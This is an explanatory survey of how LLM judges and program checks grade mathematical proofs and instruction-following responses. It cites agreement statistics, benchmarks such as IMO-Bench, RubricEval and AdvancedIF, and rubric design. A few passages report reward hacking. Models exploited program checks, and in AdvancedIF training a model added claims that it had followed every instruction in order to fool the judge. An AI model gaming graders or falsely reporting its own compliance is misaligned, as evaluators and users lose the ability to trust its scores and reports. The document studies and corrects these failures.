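Sometimes a designer can turn a complicated answer into numbers that are easy to check. One IMProofBench problem asks for a formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, and the correct formula has six cases, one for each remainder when the input is divided by 6. The follow-up questions ask for the formula's values at 3, 8 and 10,000, which are 9, 114 and 111,198,615,276. A program can check these numbers however the model wrote its formula. An administrator still verifies the automatic grades by hand and corrects any parsing errors.

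An LLM judge can read an answer in whatever form the model being graded gives it. Luong and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge by giving it the answer key and having it grade 800 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had written for Olympiad problems.

| | Judge: wrong | Judge: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human: wrong | 274 | 1 |
| Human: correct | 8 | 517 |

The judge matched the human label on 791 of the 800 solutions. Chance agreement is 0.546, so Cohen's kappa is (0.98875 − 0.546) / (1 − 0.546) = 0.975. Sensitivity is 98.5% and specificity is 99.6%. In eight of the nine errors, the judge rejected a correct answer, so a person could find those eight by rereading only the 282 rejected solutions.

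A program is still a good first step when the answers are numbers or simple formulas, because it takes little compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Any match it finds is almost certainly real, and most of its mistakes are rejections of correct answers, so the designer can send only the rejected answers to a judge.

Neither method detects an error in the answer key. Schmitt and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which the research organisation FutureHouse concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, were probably wrong. Such errors matter most for strong models. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%, while a weaker model gains marks whenever it gives the same wrong answer as the key.

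One way to find these errors is to recheck questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. A person should make the final decision on each question, because Schmitt and colleagues found that different models sometimes take the same false shortcut.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning in model-written solutions with correct final answers. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two scored similarly on final answers.

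Luong and colleagues' IMO-Bench, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, includes 60 problems that require a full proof. The name refers to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded each proof using the problem, a reference solution and grading guidelines. Human experts graded the same proofs on a scale from 0 to 7.

Across 14 models, the judge's average grades correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on the 30 basic problems and 0.93 on the 30 advanced ones. Across 170 internal systems, the correlation on the advanced problems was 0.87. But in a separate test on 1,000 individual proofs, with four possible grades, the best model, o3, chose the correct grade only 54.0% of the time.

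One of the two reasons Luong and colleagues give for the difference is averaging, which makes system-level agreement higher than item-level agreement. Suppose the judge's errors on single proofs are random, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Averaging over 30 proofs reduces the error to 2.5/√30 = 0.46 points, or 6.5% of the 7-point scale. The 14 models' scores on the basic problems ranged from 12% to 89%, so errors of that size would hardly affect the correlation. On the advanced problems, 12 of the 14 models scored below 25%, and the correlation of 0.93 depends heavily on the other two.

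The other reason is that the judges in the single-proof test were given only the problem and the proof. Without a reference solution or guidelines, they had to determine what a complete proof needed and how much credit a partial one deserved.

The 54.0% accuracy also depends on how the test defines the grades. The guidelines give 7 points for a correct proof, 6 for an almost correct one, 1 for partial progress and 0 for an incorrect one, though the experts could award any whole number. To calculate accuracy, Luong and colleagues counted expert grades of 4 to 6 as "almost" and 1 to 3 as "partial". Every mismatch counts equally, so calling a correct proof "almost correct" lowers accuracy as much as calling it "incorrect".

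The judge's verdicts were converted to 7, 6, 1 and 0 points to measure the size of its errors. o3 had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.4 points. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO was less accurate than o3, at 50.2%, but had a slightly smaller MAE of 1.3 points. Even a perfect judge would have an MAE of about 0.3 points, because it couldn't award 2, 3, 4 or 5.

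### How people label proofs

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models for 1,010 competition problems. Its 13 raters had competed in the IMO or reached the final stages of their country's selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. A yes/no label avoids disputes over partial credit, but the raters still needed rules about how many steps a correct proof may omit.

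Two raters graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate from this that each rater misgrades 5% of proofs, by solving 0.904 = (1 − p)² + p², where p is the error rate. This assumes that the raters' errors are independent. But most disagreements arose because one rater had overlooked a mistake, and a mistake that one expert overlooks is probably harder for the other to spot too, so the true error rate is likely above 5%.

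After several hundred proofs, the raters also began to receive summaries by OpenAI's o4-mini, which listed possible problems in each proof but gave no verdict. They reported that the summaries helped them find errors faster and more accurately. The summaries could also have biased their labels toward the problems that language models flag, which would make LLM judges look better when tested on those labels.

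To check for this influence, the researchers compared how often o4-mini's verdicts matched the raters' labels before and after the change, and found no significant difference. This is evidence against a large effect but not a small one. If the raters had labeled 400 proofs before the change, and agreement was about 84%, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the check could easily miss a 3-point rise. The organisers also added harder problems during the project, which makes the two periods less comparable. Showing raters the summaries for a random half of the proofs would have been a better test.

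On 292 of the proofs, GPT-5 matched the human labels 89.3% of the time with one run and 90.8% with a majority vote of five runs. Dekoninck and colleagues call this human-level, and it is close to the 90.4% agreement between two raters, although that figure comes from different proofs. Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 matched the labels 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% a judge would get by failing every proof.

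Graders need more detailed instructions to award partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a separate dataset despite the similar name, which contains 435 solutions by three models to 145 competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. One scheme awards two points for a key counting argument and allows at most three of the seven points if the proof stops there. Experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable.

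Five experts then graded the solutions from 0 to 7, and they could give credit for valid approaches that the scheme did not cover. Of the solutions, 41% were graded by more than one expert, and those experts' grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

Research-level proofs are harder to label because few people know the subject well enough. In IMProofBench, the author of each problem grades the solutions from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution). When other mathematicians regraded some of the solutions, pairs of raters gave the same grade 56.2% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.40) and were within one point of each other 89.6% of the time.

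Some of the disagreements arose because the second rater didn't know that a result cited in the solution was real. Schmitt and colleagues expect the problems' authors to make this mistake less often, which is plausible, but the regrading doesn't measure how reliable the authors are. It does show that a label from one mathematician outside the exact specialty is a weak standard for testing a judge.

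### What the judge needs to see

Ma and colleagues varied the inputs to their judges. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE) against the expert grades for single runs, in points out of seven.

| Judge's materials, besides the problem and proof | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.68 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | 1.91 | 2.37 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.83 |
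| Both | 0.96 | 1.34 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did, and only o3 did better with both than with the marking scheme alone. Taking the median of five o3 runs lowered its error slightly further, to 0.926. Without either document, o3 overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points, probably because it couldn't judge how far they were from a full solution.

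The error is low partly because the judge had the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated scheme, the judge agreed less with the experts' grades. Sharing a scheme is appropriate for an exam, where every marker should use the same one, but the 0.926 figure is too optimistic for a new problem whose marking scheme no expert has used.

Dekoninck and colleagues found much less benefit from a reference solution when judges only gave a verdict of correct or incorrect. Adding one changed the accuracy of eight judges by between −2.7 and +4.7 points, with no clear overall gain. The two results are compatible if a reference mainly helps a judge decide how much progress an incomplete proof has made, since the judge still has to follow the proof itself to find an error.

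A judge with the right materials can be useful even if its individual grades are imperfect. In another test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and Ma and colleagues' judge picked one for each problem. Human graders gave the chosen proofs an average of 4.14 out of 7. Always choosing the best proof would have given 4.62. A judge that only labeled proofs correct or incorrect reached 2.48, because it couldn't rank proofs with the same label.

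The 0–7 judge also did better than knockout and all-pairs tournaments, in which o3 compared the proofs two at a time. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that o4-mini picked better proofs through pairwise tournaments than through 0–7 scores. The marking scheme may explain the difference, since it gives a judge a fixed standard for scoring each proof on its own. If there is no scheme, comparing proofs directly is worth trying.

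### Newer judges on Olympiad proofs

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested judges on subtler errors. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted mistakes that should lower the grade by a chosen number of points. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 solutions. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time, and their quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.76.

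With a reference solution and marking scheme, every model tested with standard prompting scored below 0.70 on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), even when using the most common grade from 16 runs. Without those materials, the best reached 0.53. The models included Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 48 solutions from six problems. Planted errors may also be harder or easier to find than errors that models make themselves.

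Ospanov and colleagues also had the model write a defence of each possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each defence was. This method gives more runs to the grades that look most promising or that it has tested least. It raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's QWK from about 0.46 to 0.63, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66, the same as its best result from ordinary voting. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't be used on unsolved problems.

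### Judges that pass too many proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on more than 1,300 proofs in university mathematics. Where possible, two experts graded each proof on a six-level scale from 0 to 1, and a third expert settled disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass, and 67.7% of the proofs passed.

The table shows three of the judges. The paper doesn't state how many good proofs GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick failed, but the formula for a judge's pass rate gives approximate figures. The last column is Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

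| Judge | Pass rate | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs failed | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% | 0.23 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was closest to the experts', and Gonzalez and colleagues describe the model as the best aligned on strictness. But the rates were close partly because the good proofs DeepSeek-V3 failed offset many of the bad ones it passed. GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer errors of both kinds.

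The bias also varied by subject. On the scale from 0 to 1, Llama 4 Maverick scored combinatorics proofs 0.36 higher than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 higher. DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored complex analysis proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, marking them down for leaving out routine steps that the experts did not require.

Gonzalez and colleagues found very little preference for proofs by the judge's own model family. After they accounted for proof quality and each judge's general strictness, the effect was between −0.014 and +0.033. In Ma and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own proofs 1.42 points out of seven too high and o3's proofs 0.09 too low. About half of this 1.5-point gap probably comes from the proofs themselves, because the other two judges, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were also about 0.7 points more generous to Gemini's proofs than to o3's.

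A model can judge its own work poorly without favouring it. In Dekoninck and colleagues' study, o3 matched the human labels on 76.9% of its own proofs but on 85–88% of other models' proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own proofs. A different model is a safer judge because it is less likely to repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake in the proof.

### Cheap judges and panels

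In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) asked whether inexpensive models can replace the strongest ones as judges. Each judge received a reference solution and decided whether a proof from IMO-Bench deserved at least 6 points. On a sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdicts 87.5% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 86.0%, Claude Opus 4.7 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.0%. A judge that gave every proof a failing verdict would have agreed 71.5% of the time.

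Grading the sample cost $0.32 with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Opus in May 2026. The differences in accuracy are too small to rank these four judges, but the data rule out the possibility that the two cheap ones are more than five points worse than Opus or Gemini. Grayzel cites another 2026 study in which cheap judges trailed the strongest by about 10% when they had no reference solution. Having a reference solution probably reduces the need for a stronger model.

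Grayzel then used three cheap judges together (GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B) to grade all 1,000 proofs, of which human graders had passed 341. The sensitivity and specificity in the table are derived from the published results.

| Rule | Raw agreement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Passed proofs that people also passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 87.3% | 81% | 90% | 82% |
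| Majority of three | 86.3% | 91% | 84% | 74% |
| Unanimous pass | 87.9% | 78% | 93% | 86% |

Requiring all three judges to pass a proof reduced the number of bad proofs accepted from about 107 to 45, but it rejected 76 good ones. The rule makes sense when accepting a false proof would do harm. For comparing two systems, the majority vote is slightly better because it preserves 75% of a true difference, compared with 71% for unanimity.

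Grayzel predicted that unanimity would have the highest agreement on the 600 proofs not used in earlier experiments, but it didn't. On ProofBench, the ranking of the three judges reversed, making Gemma the best and DeepSeek the worst. In both tests, unanimity again accepted fewer bad proofs and rejected more good ones than the other rule. A designer can therefore rely on this trade-off, but needs new labels to choose the judges.

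The grading scale also caused some of the apparent errors. Of the 45 bad proofs that passed unanimously, 32 had a human grade of 4 or 5. The prompt allowed the judges to give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round these proofs down to 1, a fail, or up to 6, a pass.

### Partial credit in a university exam

Students' exam answers are usually shorter than Olympiad proofs, but they often contain incomplete reasoning that deserves partial credit. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) had six models grade about 28 submissions to a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. They used a strict prompt that required complete justification and a more generous one that gave credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording.

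| Judge | Error per question, strict | Error per question, generous | Error in total mark, strict | Error in total mark, generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Extended | 2.48 | 1.88 | 12.66 | 8.00 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking | 2.29 | 1.87 | 15.96 | 11.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.52 | 2.02 | 16.29 | 11.14 |

The generous prompt lowered the mean absolute error (MAE), measured in exam points, for all six models. Sapkota and Murshed added this prompt after seeing that the strict one made grading too harsh on this exam, so the improvement may be smaller on another exam or with another teacher.

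With the generous prompt, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same error per question but different errors in the total mark. If all of a judge's errors on a student's seven answers went in the same direction, the average error in the total would be seven times the error per question, or about 13 points for either model. ChatGPT's average error in the total was 11.25 points, which is close to that limit, so most of its errors added up instead of cancelling out. A small but consistent error can change a student's grade, so teachers should check total marks as well as marks for single questions.

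The generous prompt also lowered the correlation between Gemini's total marks and the human ones from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 students, a drop of that size could be due to chance. Even a correlation of 0.58 is too low to use Gemini's marks as final. Sapkota and Murshed recommend using models as assistants whose marks an instructor reviews. They also report practical problems with the commercial chat services. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave unusable results until they split the submissions into three batches.

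### Machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant such as Lean can remove the need for a judge. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. If Lean accepts the proof, and the proof contains no placeholders for missing steps or unapproved extra assumptions, nobody has to search it for flaws.

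A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for the largest possible value of x + y, and the formal statement claims only that x + y is never more than 5. Lean can accept a proof of that statement even if x + y never reaches 5, in which case 5 is the wrong answer. A statement that looks right may also have a different meaning, because Lean's definitions can differ from ordinary usage. In its natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0. The person checking should also look at the assumptions, because any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions.

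Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof. Benchmark developers also need to check each problem's statement only once, and Lean can then check any number of proofs of it. This makes formal proof an excellent source of "correct" labels when models write their proofs in Lean from the start.

Lean is less useful for labeling proofs in ordinary language. Someone who translates such a proof into Lean may repair a gap along the way, so the formal version can be correct when the original is not. A failed translation doesn't show that the original is wrong, because the translator may have lacked the skill or the necessary library of results. Lean also gives no partial credit.

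Dekoninck and colleagues found that, in 2025, models were far better at writing ordinary proofs than formal ones. The best formal model they considered, Goedel-Prover-V2, solved fewer than 19% of the university competition problems in PutnamBench, while human raters accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's ordinary proofs on a subset of those problems. The gap depends heavily on the system and the date, since Seed-Prover had already reached 50% in formal proofs by using repeated attempts and feedback. As formal provers improve, people will have fewer proofs to grade by hand, but they will still need to read the statements being proved.

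## Judging whether a response followed its instructions

A program can check some requirements in an instruction, such as a word limit, a required heading or a forbidden word. Others, such as a friendly tone, relevance to the question or a condition the user only implied, need judgment.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that uses only requirements that code can verify. But extra formatting marks can make an exact match fail, for example when a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold. IFEval therefore has a strict score and a loose one that tolerates such differences.

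Strong models now score so high on IFEval that it hardly separates them. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) notes that newer program-checked benchmarks such as IFBench use less familiar requirements, because models tuned to IFEval's small set do badly on requirements they haven't seen. The paper also gives an example that a program would struggle to check, in which a user rules out songs that aren't family-friendly and the model has to apply this several turns later when it makes a karaoke playlist.

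A response can also pass every program check and still be poor. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared models trained on program checks alone with models trained by a method meant to stop them from exploiting the checks. In 1,500 pairwise comparisons on IFBench, the models trained with this method won 1,065, tied 213 and lost 222.

### From an instruction to a score

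For *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues collected 1,645 conversations and had human experts write a rubric for each. In one conversation, the user wants a revised list of hikes in the Ozarks. The table shows the expert's seven rubric items and verdicts for one response, and a way to divide the checking between a program and a judge.

| Rubric item | A program can check | A judge has to check | Expert's verdict |
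|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends 5–8 hikes in the Ozarks | The number of hikes | Whether they are in the Ozarks | Met |
| Puts each trail name in a bold, italic and underlined header | The formatting | – | Not met |
| Describes each hike in 1–3 brief paragraphs | The number of paragraphs | Whether they describe the hike | Met |
| Orders hikes from shortest to longest time | The order of the stated times | Whether the times are realistic | Met |
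| Gives the time at the end of each section | The position of the time | – | Met |
| Writes times as "Xhrs Xmins" | The format | – | Met |
| Replaces two trails from the previous list | Whether the old names are gone | Whether the new trails are really different | Met |

The headers were bold but not italic or underlined, so the response met six of the seven items, or 86%. AdvancedIF counts a response as successful only if it meets every item, so this one scored zero.

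The first item requires both a certain number of hikes and a certain location, but the expert's written reason for passing it mentioned only that the response included eight hikes. By that reasoning, a list with a hike in Colorado would also have passed. *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of professional tasks, avoids this by limiting each item to a single, well-defined requirement.

The second item could cause a different error. If a program finds sections by looking for bold, italic and underlined headers, it will find none in this response, and it may then mark the items on paragraphs, order and times as failed too. The program should accept any reasonable header when it looks for sections and apply the strict rule only to the header item. Alternatively, a language model can extract the trail names and times, and a program can then count and sort them.

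### Why an overall preference is a poor label

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for two sentences without the letter "e", and a model answers, "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The sentences are fluent, but "near", "lone" and "tree" break the rule. Another model might answer "A dog ran. A cat sat", which is dull but correct. A rater who has to choose the better response may well pick the first, and a judge trained to match such choices will learn to overlook broken requirements.

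*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a benchmark that tests judges on this problem. In each of its 419 pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing preference collections and edited them until one response was objectively better. They used four methods to create the other 319, which are designed to mislead a judge.

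- **Neighbor (134 pairs):** A weak model answers the instruction. The competing response is a better-written answer to a similar but different instruction.
- **GPTInst (92 pairs):** GPT-4 alters the instruction, and ChatGPT answers the altered version.
- **GPTOut (47 pairs):** GPT-4 writes a response that looks good but is unhelpful or wrong.
- **Manual (46 pairs):** The researchers construct the pair themselves.

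For each candidate pair, Zeng and colleagues collected eight verdicts from ChatGPT-based judges and discarded the pair if most were right. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Experts agreed with one another on 94% of LLMBar, compared with 81% for people on MT-Bench when ties are left out.

With a plain prompt, GPT-4 chose the right response in 93.5% of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1% of the misleading ones. Adding a few general rules, such as giving priority to whether a response follows the instruction, raised its accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. The best prompt, which also had GPT-4 write its own criteria and reference answer for each instruction, raised it to 82.8%. ChatGPT did worse than chance on the misleading pairs, partly because the researchers had selected pairs that fooled it.

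These pairs remain hard for small judges. In *VERA* (October 2026), the strongest comparison judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters scored 60% and 57% on them. The paper's proposed method, updating the judges periodically, raised these scores to 65% and 70%, still below what GPT-4 scored with a plain prompt in 2023. We can't infer from these results how the largest current models would do.

To get useful labels for instruction following, a designer should ask people whether each response met each requirement, not which response they prefer.

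### RubricEval: testing judges on single items

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) tests judges on 3,486 instances, each consisting of an instruction, a response and one rubric item. The judge decides whether the response meets the item. The items come from six earlier benchmarks, with 64% from AdvancedIF, and people wrote or checked all of them. Nine open models wrote the responses, so the failures are ones that models actually make.

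Models also produced the labels, in three stages. Pan and colleagues started from 20,685 rubric items.

1. Four models each judged a response's whole checklist in one call. They were DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed.
2. The same four models judged each remaining item separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, their verdict became the label. These 2,034 instances form the EASY set.
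3. For items still in dispute, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons and gave their own verdicts. If these two agreed, their verdict became the label. These 1,452 instances form the HARD set, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Two people then independently checked a random sample of 160 labels and settled their differences by discussion. They agreed with the models' labels 85.0% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.702. If the people were right, about one label in seven is wrong, and a perfect judge would score about 85% on the benchmark.

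The table gives balanced accuracy on the HARD set for nine of the 12 judges tested.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Part in making the labels |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 84.8% | Final verdict |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.0% | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.9% | None |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.9% | None |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.6% | Final verdict |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | First two stages |
| GPT-4o | 56.0% | None |
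| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.7% | First two stages |

How the labels were made affects this ranking. o3 came first, but it had helped decide every label in the set. DeepSeek-R1 had the same role and came only fifth of the nine, so the advantage isn't overwhelming. DeepSeek-R1 presumably ranked lower because it changed many of its verdicts after reading the other models' reasons. Gemini 3 Pro came second, and its result is more convincing than o3's because it had no part in the labeling.

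The low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also partly due to how the HARD set was selected. It contains only items on which the four original judges disagreed, so at least one judge was wrong on every item. If they repeated their earlier verdicts, their average raw accuracy couldn't exceed 75%. GPT-4o was not one of the four, but its accuracy still fell from 84.4% on the EASY set to 56.0% on the HARD set, which is close to guessing. None of these figures estimates accuracy in ordinary use, because the benchmark excludes all items easy enough for the four judges to agree on immediately.

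### Which items the judges got wrong

Pan and colleagues sorted the items into 13 types and compared Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges of each type. On average, the four judges were least accurate at deciding whether a response completed a required task (75%), kept to a role (76%), reached a required quality (76%) or stayed on topic (77%). For one role item, the judge has to decide whether the response sounds like a very shy 11-year-old girl, and two careful people could easily disagree about that.

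The paper also lists format as a common weakness, but its results barely support this. The four judges averaged 78% on format items and 79% overall, and o3-mini did better on format than on most other types. Accuracy varied more between judges, from 71% for GPT-4o to 86% for GPT-OSS-120B, than between the 13 item types, whose averages ranged from 75% to 82%.

The judges differed most on items about order, such as whether a list runs from oldest to newest. GPT-OSS-120B got 95% of these right and GPT-4o got 61%. A program can often check order perfectly once it has the dates, so it is a good alternative to a judge for these items.

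### One item at a time or all together

Pan and colleagues also compared grading one item per call with grading the whole checklist in one call, with and without written reasons. The table shows balanced accuracy on a sample of the benchmark.

| Method | GPT-4.1, EASY | GPT-4.1, HARD | Qwen2.5-32B, EASY | Qwen2.5-32B, HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasons | 69% | 51% | 66% | 49% |
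| Whole checklist, reasons first | 80% | 59% | 77% | 58% |
| One item, no reasons | 87% | 56% | 80% | 51% |
| One item, reasons first | 96% | 63% | 88% | 63% |

When judges gave reasons, assessing each checklist item in a separate call raised their accuracy by 11 to 16 points on the EASY set but only 4 to 5 points on the HARD set. The EASY figures exaggerate the benefit because that set consists of items on which four judges, including GPT-4.1, disagreed when they saw the whole checklist and agreed when they saw each item separately. The HARD figures are a better guide to the benefit.

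Writing reasons first helped by 7 to 12 points in every comparison. In the BIGGEN-Bench study, by contrast, reasoning made almost no difference once the prompt included criteria and a reference answer. Reasoning may help more here because checking a requirement often involves counting or searching through the response.

The grading method also affects how much the scores depend on the judge. Three judges graded the same responses from a small Qwen model. When they saw whole checklists and gave no reasons, the share of requirements they counted as met ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. When they graded each item separately and gave reasons, the range narrowed to 62–74%.

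### Where the rubric items come from

In AdvancedIF, the person who wrote a prompt also wrote its rubric, so the items should match what that person meant. Other experts reviewed the rubrics over several rounds. To check the judges, He and colleagues had people mark whether responses met each item, then compared the judges' verdicts with the human ones using F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of a judge's positive verdicts that match the human verdicts, and recall is the share of positive human verdicts that the judge also gives.

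o3-mini, which graded the benchmark, had an F1 of 0.723. Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.515 with the same prompt and 0.728 after training on experts' verdicts. A judge with a score of 0.72 still makes many errors, and without knowing how often people agree with each other, we can't tell how many of those errors a better judge could avoid. The benchmark's top two models, GPT-5 at 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro at 74.7%, are too close to rank with much confidence from o3-mini's grades.

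Users can also define their own items. *iRULER* (2026) presents a tool for revising text with user-defined rubrics. Two English writing tutors scored essays, and their total scores agreed more closely with a judge that used the rubric (quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, of 0.88) than with one that didn't (0.76). Because there were only two tutors, this is modest evidence that a rubric brings a judge's scores closer to people's.

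Using models is the cheapest way to write rubric items, but models miss some requirements and invent others. He and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics, and its items matched those of experts with an F1 of 0.790. If precision and recall were equal, the model would find about eight of every ten expert items and add about two that the experts didn't list. Breaking one of the missing requirements would then not lower a response's score, even if the judge applied every listed item correctly. *Xpertbench* uses models only for a first draft, which one expert rewrites and a second expert reviews.

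Missing items matter especially when developers train a model on the scores. In early experiments for *AdvancedIF*, the model learned to add sentences claiming that it had followed all the instructions, which misled the judge into passing its responses. The researchers added one item against such self-evaluation and another against responses that break off mid-sentence, and they report that this solved the problem.

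A wrong rubric item can be just as harmful, because a judge could apply it perfectly and still reward worse answers. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that gave credit for visible self-checking. Models trained on them learned to rewrite and recheck their work repeatedly, and did so in 48.1% of attempts at a set of competition problems, often without finishing.

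A designer can check a rubric for faults before using the judge. One way is to write a response that any expert would accept and see whether it meets every item. Another is to write a bad response that meets as many items as possible. The rubric needs revision if the good response fails or the bad one passes.

### Lenient and strict judges

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges were too strict, whereas the judges of programming feedback in an earlier section were too lenient. Models wrote research plans for goals taken from published papers, and a language model drew ten rubric items for each goal from the paper. For 100 machine-learning goals, three experts decided whether two competing plans met each item. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the same plans.

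The judges agreed with most of the experts 89–98% of the time when those experts marked an item as unmet, but only 22–49% of the time when they marked it as met. Cohen's kappa was between 0.10 and 0.25.

Partial fulfilment can produce this pattern even if neither the experts nor the judge misreads a plan. For example, out of 100 items, the experts might pass every item that the plan addresses, while the judge passes only those that the plan handles without a weakness.

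| How the plan handles the item | Items | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 25 | Not met | Not met |
| Addresses it, with a weakness | 45 | Met | Not met |
| Handles it fully | 30 | Met | Met |

The judge agrees with all 25 of the experts' failures but only 30 of their 75 passes, or 40%. Kappa is 0.25, even though the judge and the experts see the same plan and differ only in the threshold they set for a pass.

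The experts and judges in the study applied different standards. The judges had to check seven conditions for every item, including whether the plan was specific, well justified, free of overlooked flaws and efficient, and mark the item unmet if the plan violated any of them. The experts' guidelines listed the same conditions and told them to be strict, but Goel and colleagues report that the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. Under the written rule, the judges may have been right in many of the disputed cases.

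But some of the strictness was probably error. If a judge wrongly finds a violation of each of the seven conditions 10% of the time, independently, it will pass a flawless item only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time. The researchers had also prompted the judges to list the plan's weaknesses before grading, because smaller judges were too lenient. The three judges agreed fairly well with one another on whether a plan covered an item's criteria (kappa of 0.57–0.63) but much less on whether it had overlooked flaws (0.20–0.34), so their verdicts on flaws are less trustworthy.

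The judges were strict, but they and the experts found a similar difference between the two models. The experts passed 73.8% of items for the original model and 79.8% for the trained one, a gain of 6 points. On the full test set of 685 goals, the three judges' average rose from 25.6% to 31.4%, also about 6 points. The two sets of goals differ, so the close match may be luck.

The simplest remedy is to give partial fulfilment its own label. In MCJudgeBench, three people marked a shared sample of requirements as met, partly met or not met, and their Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) was 0.88. The designer can then calculate both a lenient and a strict pass rate from the same labels. The designer should also report accuracy for each label, because the most common label can dominate the overall result. In MCJudgeBench, 85% of the 653 requirements were met, and Lee and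 colleagues found that judges with strong overall results could still be unreliable on the other two labels.

### When the judge and the raters read a requirement differently

In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) studied ways of steering what a model writes about. Their judge, OLMo2-32B, scored each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it followed its prompt. The researchers also scored 1,200 responses themselves, using the judge's instructions. They measured agreement with the judge using linear weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement in proportion to the gap between the two scores. Kappa was 0.456 for following the prompt and 0.620 for fluency.

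In 176 cases, the researchers gave a 1 and the judge gave a 2. Most were like the response to the prompt "Explain a belief", which defined a belief as a deep personal conviction, often based on experience and education. The judge accepted the definition as an explanation, but the researchers wanted the model to choose a particular belief, such as reincarnation, and explain it.

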